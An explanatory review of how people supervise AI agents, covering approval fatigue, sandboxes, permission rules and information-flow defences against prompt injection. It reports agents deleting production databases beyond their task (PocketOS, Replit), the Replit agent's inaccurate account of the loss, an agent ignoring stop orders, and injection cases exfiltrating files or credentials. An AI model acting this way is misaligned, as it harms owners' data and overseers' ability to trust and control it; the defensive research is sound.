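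In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 per cent of respondents said they read agents' requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved them by default. Most said they were more careful with certain requests, including those to write, delete or gain higher privileges (77 per cent) and unexpected ones (64 per cent).

Reading only the unusual requests closely is a reasonable way to handle dozens of them, but the user first has to notice that a request is unusual, and habituation makes that less likely. This could explain why most practitioners reported checking deletions carefully while most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. However, the two studies had different participants, and the testers' lack of any personal stake could also explain the difference. A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over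 time, and Salerno and colleagues think the real share is probably higher.

Interviews by Salerno and colleagues show some of the pressures to approve agents' requests without careful review. One practitioner complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it. The researchers therefore warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. A system that learns from such approvals would learn to allow requests the user had been too busy to read.

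### Watching and interrupting instead of approving

Some users who approve actions less carefully may be supervising the agent by interrupting it instead. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

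Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with experienced users no longer approving each step but intervening when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more cautiously, stressing that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but about nine in ten turns still ran without an interruption. Part of the increase may also come from harder tasks, which need more guidance no matter who supervises them.

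The reasons for interrupting matter more for security. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone the wrong way, and 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People who watch an agent seem mainly to steer it towards the result they want. That can prevent overreach, which often starts with a misunderstanding. It is weak protection against a single harmful command, because half of all turns in Claude Code last less than about 45 seconds and a deletion takes a fraction of that time.

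It is also unclear how closely people watch agents work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. Monitoring was rare. Most participants never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at logs usually only glanced at them. Participants noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

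By contrast, 57 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69 per cent of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary. The methods explain some of the difference. Someone who only glances at the output occasionally can still tick a box for "watching", whereas an interviewer can ask what the person does. The interviews are also a year older, and 12 of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same large technology company.

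Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their participants skipped monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. But people do not necessarily supervise longer tasks more closely. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that while agents run, some developers supervise other agents and some do something unrelated. A user who comes back from another project to an approval request has to work out what the agent was doing before judging whether the command makes sense.

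The 17 developers discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. Some were thorough, including one who read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system. Others took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct or assuming that the agent had followed its plan. Even a line-by-line review comes too late to stop an agent from deleting data, and it may never reveal that the agent sent data elsewhere. A record of the agent's actions would help reveal such transfers, but only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did.

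### What happened with browser warnings

Browser makers dealt with a similar problem a decade earlier. Akhawe and Felt studied how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox in the spring and early summer of 2013. They measured the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
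| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be trying to steal information by deception | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most of these warnings, contrary to the common belief that users ignore all security messages. The exception was Chrome's connection warning. Warnings about malicious and deceptive sites were almost always correct, whereas connection warnings often appeared because a harmless site was set up badly. Approval requests from agents are more like connection warnings, since nearly all of them concern harmless actions. False alarms are only part of the explanation, however, because Firefox users continued past connection warnings less than half as often as Chrome users did. Firefox could save a user's decision about a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit.

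The timing of people's clicks suggested fatigue. When Chrome showed a connection warning for the most common reason, about half of those who continued did so within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds when the reason was an expired certificate, which was much rarer. Akhawe and Felt concluded that people dismissed familiar warnings faster and more often, and advised designers to limit the number of warnings.

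Technical knowledge did not clearly protect people. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, continued past Firefox's warnings about deceptive sites 35 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for Windows users, although Linux offers no special defence against a site that tricks people into typing a password. Developers who know their commands may likewise feel more confident and click quickly through an agent's requests.

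In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's connection warning. They hoped people would understand the threat well enough to make an informed decision or, failing that, would at least choose the safe option. They replaced technical terms with short, plain sentences, made the button for returning to safety bright blue, and put the link for continuing behind a button marked "Advanced".

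A field experiment separated the effect of the wording from that of the visual design. People turned back at 30.9 per cent of the old warnings. The new text raised this only to 32.1 per cent in the old design, but to 58.3 per cent in the new one. When Google released the redesign to all Chrome users, the share rose from 37 to 62 per cent and was still 61 per cent several months later, so the improvement was not due only to novelty.

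The redesign changed what people did much more than what they understood. Felt and colleagues tested the wording in short online surveys with more than 7,500 responses. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked a hacker reading the email or the computer catching malicious software. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 38 per cent with the old text to 49 per cent with the new one, which is no better than guessing between the two answers. The new text did not help people identify which data was at risk or judge when a warning was likely to be a false alarm. Felt and colleagues were disappointed, because they considered understanding the more important goal.

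Designers of approval requests could copy the visual methods of browser warnings and make refusal the easy choice. A person who turns back at a browser warning loses only a visit to a website, but an agent's user who refused by default would stop mostly harmless work, and would probably soon write a broad allow rule or switch approval off. A design that makes people refuse more often raises both the catch rate and the false alarm rate unless it also helps them tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Felt and colleagues could not check whether their design helped people tell real threats from false alarms, because they could not tell which warnings came from real attacks.

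Agents' requests could do better on this point by showing what a command will affect, as the improved request for deleting branches does. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that such previews would lead to closer review and better decisions, which they leave for future studies to test. They also warn that a preview might only make people more confident in whatever they decide.

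## Limits and written rules set before the agent starts

A user can make some security decisions once, before the agent starts, instead of answering a request each time. One way is to limit the agent's scope, meaning the files, tools, networks and accounts it may use without asking. Another is to write a policy, meaning a rule about what the agent may or may not do. In the branch case, a user could withhold the login for the shared server or forbid the agent to delete branches there. With either choice, nobody would have to judge a git command in the middle of other work.

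### Where a limit takes effect

The program around the model can enforce limits by checking each tool call against stored rules, as Claude Code does before it asks the user anything. Such rules are easy to write and can apply to a single tool or command, but the program checks only the call. If a rule lets the agent run a project's tests, the program does not examine what the test script does.

A sandbox moves enforcement to the operating system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes one for the shell commands that Claude Code runs. The operating system lets a command, and any script or program it starts, change files only in the working folder. Network traffic has to pass through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which connects only to approved sites and asks the user about new ones. Anthropic considers both limits necessary because an agent with free network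 access could send out any secret it managed to read, and one with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

According to Anthropic's documentation, this sandbox restricts only shell commands, while Claude Code's built-in file tools and any connected tool servers still run directly on the user's machine. A process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it, so a hasty approval can let a command run without the limits.

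A virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, is a stronger barrier. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company chose one for its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, because it did not expect ordinary office workers to judge shell commands. Code that the agent runs there can reach only the folders the user has shared, and the user's passwords stay outside. The user can share a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them. The isolation also prevents employers' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to rely on exported logs after the event.

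None of these barriers controls what an agent does on a remote service once it has a working login, so the service itself has to limit what each account or access token may do. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a production database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the agent's token to manage web domains, but the service did not restrict it to that use. Crane, who spoke for the company, said nobody there knew that the token could also delete data. Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, explains that the agent found the token on disk and that Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion at once, with no way to undo it. People who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it.

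A proxy can add finer permissions where a service's own are too coarse. In the web version of Claude Code, a proxy holds the user's real git login, which never enters the sandbox. The proxy checks which branch the agent is trying to change and adds the login only if it is the branch chosen for the session. Git uses the same operation, "push", to upload work and to delete branches on the server, so this check should also stop an agent from deleting colleagues' branches.

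### Open and closed defaults

Nobody can list every file and command in advance, so the default for unlisted cases matters a great deal. An open default lets the agent do anything that no rule forbids, while a closed default lets it do only what a rule allows. Wang and colleagues cite Aider, a coding agent with no sandbox, as an example of an open default, and Codex, which works in a container without network access, as an example of a closed one. They find the open default convenient but prone to incidents, and the closed default safe but obstructive.

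When the rules miss a case, an agent with a closed default refuses or asks for approval, so the user notices the gap and can fix it in seconds. With an open default, the agent goes ahead, and the user may learn of the action from the damage. This favours a closed default for irreversible actions, although every needless refusal gives the user a reason to loosen the rules.

Claude Code's sandbox combines fixed limits with approval requests. The agent can read files freely, write only in the workspace, and use the network only after approval. Most commands within those limits run without a request. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut approval requests by 84 per cent in its own use.

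The figure measures interruptions and comes from people at Anthropic, which builds the product. The company calls the reduction safe, but it does not compare how often harm occurred with and without the sandbox or report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. Fewer requests should slow habituation, but Anthropic's paid testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session.

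### Harm inside the limits

A sandbox cannot prevent the kind of overreach that Salerno and colleagues heard about in interviews, where an agent exceeds its task without leaving the permitted workspace, because it controls access without any information about the task. If the agent can write to the project folder, it can also overwrite a day's unsaved work there. Similarly, an agent that uploads its work to a code server needs a connection to that server, so a network limit that allows the upload also allows a command to delete old branches, which goes to the same address.

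Anthropic learned from an outside report that a malicious file could make Claude Cowork upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on a service Cowork needed to run. The proxy let the data through because the service's address was on the approved list. Anthropic now advises treating each approved address as permission to use every function available there, and its proxy rejects requests to that service that carry credentials other than the user's.

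Limits on access have an advantage over checks of intention because they work even when the user's instruction is malicious. In an exercise inside Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A reviewer comparing the action with the user's request would have found nothing wrong, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials or to the outside address would have prevented the leak. This is a problem for Wang and colleagues' view that the user is the only reliable source on what an action is for, since an attacker can reach the agent through the user.

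### How scope widens

Users usually change the limits they set. Wang and colleagues describe "scope creep", in which each click on "always allow" expands the agent's permissions, while products offer no systematic way to reduce them.

The widening happens because an allow rule usually matches a pattern instead of a single command. A guide to Claude Code's permissions from Inventive HQ, for example, explains a rule that matches git's command for saving changes, whatever inputs follow it. A programmer who tires of approving uploads might write the same kind of rule for everything that begins with `git push`, thinking only of uploads. But `git push` can also delete branches on the server, so the agent could then remove colleagues' branches without asking for approval.

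A rule that allows any Python command is wider still, since a Python program can do almost anything the user's account can. Anthropic reported that 49.5 per cent of Claude Code's active command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands in June 2026, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5 per cent had rules allowing every command and 43 per cent had rules that in effect allowed any code, but its wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had removed the limit almost entirely, whereas if they are shares of those who had written rules, about a quarter of all active users had done so.

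Other shortcuts were more common. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either run Claude Code with its checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Some of the 25 per cent of interactive sessions that began with the checks bypassed may have been reasonably safe, because Anthropic supplies a container in which Claude Code can run unattended without approvals. The figures do not separate people who used such a container from people who gave the agent access to their whole machine.

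### Narrowing it again

Claude Code's auto mode ignores allow rules that are broad enough to let any code run, but still applies narrower ones. It doesn't change the settings file, so the broad rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Auto mode also has "hard denies", which are actions that its reviewer should never approve, even at the user's request, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can also add their own prohibitions.

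Temporary credentials limit what an agent can access without anyone having to remember to restrict it. Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for each session, and Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's login. If PocketOS had used a token that expired after the domain work, the token the agent found on the disk would no longer have worked.

A service can also reduce the damage from excessive scope. After the PocketOS incident, Railway recovered the data and extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface. The agent's permissions stay as broad as before, but the owner has time to notice a deletion.

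### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app by describing it in plain language to a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system.

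SaaStr's own account identifies the shared database as the biggest problem. The app used one database for both development and live use, so the agent could change live records whenever it worked on the app. Lemkin's team had assumed that the development and live databases were separate. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* confirms that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production at the time. The freeze was only an instruction. SaaStr repeated it many times, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but had no way to make the platform enforce it.

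Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an over-broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production data. They are right about the access, which better instructions would not have changed, but their wording implies that somebody chose a bad setting. According to SaaStr, the fault was in the platform's default, and the customer had no separate development database to confine the agent to.

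The agent later wrote, when asked about it, that it had panicked when its queries came back empty and that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin restored it, which is a good reason to distrust the rest of the agent's explanation.

Replit announced separate databases, better recovery tools and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can access the production database only through a read-only copy. However, the agent can still change the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, and publishing the app applies that change to the production database. Replit flags changes that could destroy data and waits for the user's approval. This concentrates the risk in one decision at a predictable moment, when the user has at least some reason to pay attention, but the protection still depends on the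 user reading what Replit flags.

### From instructions to enforced rules

The code freeze was the weakest form of policy, a sentence that the model was supposed to obey. Many coding agents read standing instructions of this kind from a file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or .cursorrules for Cursor, where programmers write rules like "never delete branches on the server". Wang and colleagues consider this no better than asking the agent to promise to behave, because an injected instruction may have misled the same model that interprets the rule. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a case that supports their view. A safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when told to.

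Rules in plain language are useful for limits that no ordinary program could check, such as a programmer's instruction to "ask me before you do anything my colleagues would notice". Such a rule probably prevents some mistakes, but nobody should rely on it where one failure would be serious.

A formal rule gives up that flexibility in exchange for exact enforcement by a separate program. For the old branches, it might read:

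$$\text{deletes}(c,b)\;\wedge\;\text{server}(b)\;\wedge\;b\notin L\;\Rightarrow\;\text{block}(c)$$

Here *c* is the command, *b* is any branch that it would delete, and *L* is the list of server branches that the user agreed, before the task began, could be deleted. The program finds the branches that match the command's search pattern, checks which are on the server, and looks up each of those in *L*. If any are missing, the program blocks the whole command. If *L* is empty, the agent can delete only local branches. The check doesn't use a model, so text hidden in a malicious file cannot change the result.

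The difficult step is working out what a command will delete. A rule that only looks for `git push --delete` would miss git's shorter form of the same command, which puts a colon before the branch name, and any script that contacts the server directly. A safer design replaces the agent's general command line with a deletion tool that accepts only a branch's name and location. Alternatively, a proxy in front of the server can apply the rule to every request it receives.

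Progent and AgentSpec are general systems for such rules. Progent checks each tool call against formal rules about tools and their inputs, and lets the user choose among three responses when a call breaks a rule. AgentSpec accepts policies that users write as program code. Michael and Roesner classify both as having a formal basis, but only Progent as having fully predictable enforcement. They also note that AgentSpec's designers do not define a threat model, an account of which attackers and failures the system should withstand. Neither system is among the twelve proposals that try to keep the user's effort low, and Wang and colleagues doubt that ordinary users could write in such notations.

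A model could write the rules instead. Wang and colleagues report that automatically generated rules for AgentSpec reached a recall of 70.96 per cent, meaning the model produced about 71 of every 100 rules that the tests required. If the missing rules were distributed at random, a task that needed five rules would get all five only 18 per cent of the time. Recall varies with the tasks and hazards in a test, so this figure is a poor guide to any particular coding agent. Recall also doesn't count unnecessary rules that block useful work.

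The effect of a missing rule depends on the default. If the generated rules are prohibitions and everything else is allowed, the agent needs no approval to take a dangerous action that the model overlooked. If the rules are permissions and everything else is blocked, the same omission leads to an extra request to the user. The danger then comes from permissions that the model should not have written, which recall does not measure.

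Yan tried to avoid formal notation with a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into plain categories, such as tools that delete things, based on their names and descriptions. The program then applies the user's rule for each category. In a test on 100 previously unseen tools, its categories matched human judges' choices for the main type of action for 90 per cent of tools, but for the full set of actions for only 69 per cent. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The rules failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4 per cent of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the missed tools to 11 per cent but raised needless interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security barrier by itself.

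### When users write the rules themselves

Yan also tested whether such rules protect people when the sorting is perfect. In August 2026, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were part of its assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

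One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the person. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

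| | Approval of each action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than people who used automatic review, although the second gap was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The automatic reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the person and blocked none itself, so its results show how people answered a shorter list of requests and don't show how a reviewer that can refuse would perform.

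Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited more only for the rule-writing group because it was small. That could have skewed the comparison, but among the people assigned at random, the gap between the rule-writing group and the group asked to approve each action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

The rules failed mainly because they settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions across the 35 participants, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 went to the participants as approval requests, and they approved 133.

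The reluctance to commit was partly due to the broad categories. Deletion covered both an obvious piece of junk mail and an old work record, so neither "allow" nor "never" fitted every case. But every action involving private information in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing legitimate. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask". They could not know in advance what would come up that day, so keeping the decision open presumably seemed prudent.

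It is harder to explain why the rule-writers then approved so much more than the other groups did. Selection explains some of the difference, since people who felt strongly enough to choose "never" did not get the request. But it cannot explain the final outcome, which includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Even if people had refused all 15 actions that ran under "allow" rules, 54 per cent of the overreach would still have gone ahead, compared with 40 per cent in the group that approved each action. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because the rule-writers answered fewer requests than that group. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel already protected, but Yan did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

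The rule-writers' wishes also changed quickly. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants what an assistant should do in similar situations. The rule-writers were later asked to approve 56 overreach actions of a kind they had answered "never" to, and they approved 24.

Not every approval was a mistake. Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm the flight as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but 88 per cent of the people asked to approve each action allowed it, as did all 31 rule-writers who received the request. The money and messages were imaginary, which may have made people more relaxed. The session also lasted only about 11 minutes, which left little time for the rules to be worth the effort of writing them.

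Yan's participants wrote their rules before the assistant had done anything and kept nearly every decision open. Programmers who let Claude Code run any Python command do almost the opposite, often writing their rules after many interruptions and leaving nearly every decision to the agent. The two groups also differ in expertise, but neither wrote many rules that were narrow and firm.

Yan proposes that software show users examples of the requests they will get before they pick "ask". After several similar approvals, it could also suggest a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. For a programmer who keeps approving uploads to the same branch, the equivalent rule would allow uploads to that branch alone, and the agent would still have to ask before every deletion on the server.

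## Tracking where data came from to reduce questions to the user

Information-flow control records where an agent's data came from, so it can distinguish an upload that the user asked for from one that a malicious web page suggested. A rule that allows uploads to one branch cannot make this distinction. Under information-flow control, every piece of data the agent handles carries labels, anything the agent derives from that data inherits them, and a program checks the labels before the agent takes a consequential action. Security researchers developed the method for ordinary software in the 1970s. Since 2025, several groups have adapted it to AI agents, mainly to defend against prompt injection. They have tested it mostly on simulated office work such as email, banking and travel bookings, so their results may not apply to coding agents.

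### Labels and the rules that check them

A label records whether the data is trustworthy, meaning that no outsider could have tampered with it. The user's own request normally counts as trusted, while an email from a stranger does not. The label also records who may read the data.

When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label in both respects. Write a label as (*t*, *R*), where *t* is true if the data is trusted and *R* is the set of people who may read it. Then

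$$(t_1,R_1)\sqcup(t_2,R_2)=(t_1\wedge t_2,\;R_1\cap R_2)$$

A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is labeled untrusted, and only people with access to both documents may read it. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a conversation influenced a language model's next step, so by default each action gets the combined label of everything the model has read so far.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two rules that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context, before any untrusted text entered the conversation. An action that sends data to someone may go ahead if that condition holds or if every recipient may already read the data:

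$$t_c\;\vee\;S\subseteq R_d$$

Here *t<sub>c</sub>* is true if the context is trusted, *S* is the set of recipients, and *R<sub>d</sub>* is the set of people who may read the data. Actions without consequences, such as reading a file, always pass. The second condition lets an agent forward a report to colleagues who already have access to it, even after the agent has read a stranger's email. At worst, an attacker could make the agent send people something they were already allowed to see.

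### An outside email and a salary file

Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise the day's email. One message from a supplier contains hidden instructions to send the company's salary file to an outside address. Only the manager and the personnel department may read that file.

| Step | Is the conversation trusted? | Who may read its contents? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for a summary | Yes | Anyone | None needed |
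| The agent reads the supplier's email | No | The manager and the supplier | Passes, because reading has no consequences |
| The agent follows the hidden text and opens the salary file | No | The manager | Passes, for the same reason |
| The agent tries to send the file to the outside address | No | The manager | Fails, because the conversation is untrusted and the recipient may not read the file |

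The program stops the message without having to recognise the hidden text as an attack. Even if the text deceives the model, it cannot change the labels, because the tool that fetches email attaches them according to facts such as the sender, and ordinary code combines them.

The same check catches some leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent that answers email for Alex has read a preview of sales figures from Priya and a message from Marco, who is not yet allowed to see the figures. Only Alex could read both messages, so the agent may not send Marco a reply based on them without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could send the reply without asking.

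If Alex had to approve every message, Alex would get a request in both cases. With labels, Alex gets one only when the reply might reveal information, and the request can show the untrusted source and the people who would gain access. An attacker cannot alter those labels but may still influence other parts of the request, such as the agent's description of what it is doing. Kolluri and colleagues leave it to future work to design an approval screen that resists such manipulation.

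The order of the agent's steps also affects how often it has to ask the user. Suppose the manager wants it to send a supplier an internal price list and summarise the supplier's latest email. If the agent sends the list first, it doesn't need to ask, because only the manager's request has influenced that action. If it reads the email first, it has to ask the manager before sending the list.

### Keeping outside text away from the planner

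Once an agent has read a stranger's email, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, a problem that researchers call label creep. One remedy, which Willison proposed in 2023, is to split the work between two models. The model that plans the task can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this idea in CaMeL (2025). As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planner turns the user's request into a short Python program before anything reads the outside data. Hidden text in an email therefore cannot add a step that sends the salary file, but it can still corrupt a legitimate step, for example by making the quarantined model extract the wrong address for a reply. To guard against this, CaMeL labels each value with its sources and permitted readers,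 and checks the labels whenever the program calls a tool.

Fixing the program in advance also limits what the agent can do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer, points out that the design cannot handle tasks whose steps are in the untrusted data, such as a request to do everything on an emailed to-do list.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible design called FIDES. It replaces untrusted text with a placeholder, which the planner can pass to a tool or to the quarantined model without reading the text. The planner may open the placeholder, but the conversation then becomes untrusted. It can instead send the quarantined model a question with only a few possible answers, such as whether any email requests a meeting. A yes or no answer leaves almost no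 room for an injected instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on that answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks that researchers can combine with prompt injections. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, an undefended agent carried out 152 injected tasks, FIDES without the label checks carried out 21, and FIDES with them carried out none, after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. The checks also stopped every injection against a simple agent that read everything, so the placeholders mainly helped the agent get its work done. Without attacks, the undefended agent completed an average of 84 per cent of tasks across four kinds of work, compared with 42 per cent for the simple agent with checks and 50 per cent for FIDES with checks.

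*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach to label creep. Before each action, a screening model predicts which earlier parts of the conversation are relevant, and the labels on those parts determine the action's label. RTBAS then hides from the agent every part with a more restrictive label. If the screening model wrongly marks a malicious email as irrelevant, the agent never receives the email, so the mistake can disrupt the task but cannot allow the attack. If an action fails the check, RTBAS prompts the user.

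On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its rules and completed about 2 per cent fewer tasks than an undefended agent. This figure somewhat understates the loss from using RTBAS, because both agents were under attack and injections also disrupt an undefended agent's work. Without attacks, the loss was 10 per cent with one screener and 7.4 per cent with another. In simulated workplace chat, where many tasks require acting on untrusted websites, RTBAS completed 22 or 33 per cent of tasks, depending on the screener. However, the test skipped every action that needed the user's confirmation, so RTBAS would have completed more tasks with a user who confirmed the legitimate actions.

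Zhong and colleagues also measured unnecessary requests to the user in 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks involving private data. An agent that asked before every action made unnecessary requests in 11 tasks, while RTBAS with its better screener did so in 3. RTBAS failed to ask when it should have in 4 tasks.

### Planning to avoid requests

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that such tests overstate the drawbacks of labels. The tests compare an agent that uses labels but cannot ask for approval with an undefended agent that never needs approval. Many real agents ask before every consequential action, so a better measure is how many of those requests labels can eliminate.

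They propose two measures. Suppose an agent attempts *n* tasks and completes a set *C* of them, and that *v<sub>i</sub>* of its actions in task *i* fail the label check and so require a person. Then

$$\text{load}=\sum_{i\in C}v_i\qquad\qquad \text{TCR@}k=\frac{|\{i\in C:\;v_i\le k\}|}{n}$$

The load is the total number of requests across completed tasks. TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* requests each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes alone.

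The agent Prudentia adds planning to FIDES. FIDES does not give its planner the rules, so the planner may open an untrusted email unnecessarily and have its later actions blocked. Prudentia gives the planner the rules and the current label. Before opening a placeholder, the planner must explain why it needs the contents and list the actions it plans to take afterwards.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data rather than approve each action. If an email contains a to-do list of ten consequential tasks, endorsing the email makes it trusted, and the agent can do all ten after a single request. If the agent only needs to show the user what the email contains, it opens the email without asking, because none of its later actions will need a trusted context.

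The table gives average results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed without any request | Total requests in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Asks only when the label check fails | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed about one request for every eleven tasks it completed, compared with roughly three for every four under ordinary approval. Labels alone removed less than a quarter of the requests, so most of the reduction with this model came from planning with the rules in mind.

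The benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia made three times as many requests as FIDES and finished fewer tasks without help. Part of the gap in requests arises because the measure ignores failed tasks, which favours an agent that gives up on difficult ones. But Prudentia also finished fewer tasks without help, which suggests that GPT-4o planned badly too. Models newer than GPT-5 would probably plan even better than GPT-5 does.

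On a second benchmark, WASP, Prudentia resisted every injection and made no requests to the user. WASP's tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit, which an agent can do without reading any untrusted text.

Both measures count a task as successful on the assumption that a person would approve its requests. Kolluri and colleagues' claim that no attack succeeds also assumes that a person would stop any injected action that reaches them. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so the guarantee avoids relying on human attention only if the program blocks actions that fail its checks instead of asking the person. Endorsement makes even more depend on one answer, because if the email with ten tasks also hides an eleventh from an attacker, endorsing the email makes that instruction trusted too. A person may read one request more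 carefully than ten, but nobody has tested whether people can spot an injection in a document they are asked to endorse.

### The work and expense of labels

Planning around the rules takes extra steps. With GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about four to ten times as much per task as a simple agent with label checks, but still averaged less than seven US cents. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

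Labelling the data takes more human effort. To connect a new set of tools to Microsoft's experimental labelling program, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's results, write code that carries labels from inputs to results, and choose or write a rule. A wrong label undermines every later decision that relies on it. In one RTBAS test, the system did not track a possible injection in text that was labelled as trusted because the user had written it.

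The tracking can also miss leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that starts with a variable meaning "rich" and changes it only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret, even though its value reveals something about the balance. A later step can pass that information to an outsider. An attacker would still need to get such code into the plan, which CaMeL makes difficult. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose label tracking comes with a computer-checked proof. It resisted attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's checks switched off. Switching the checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate.

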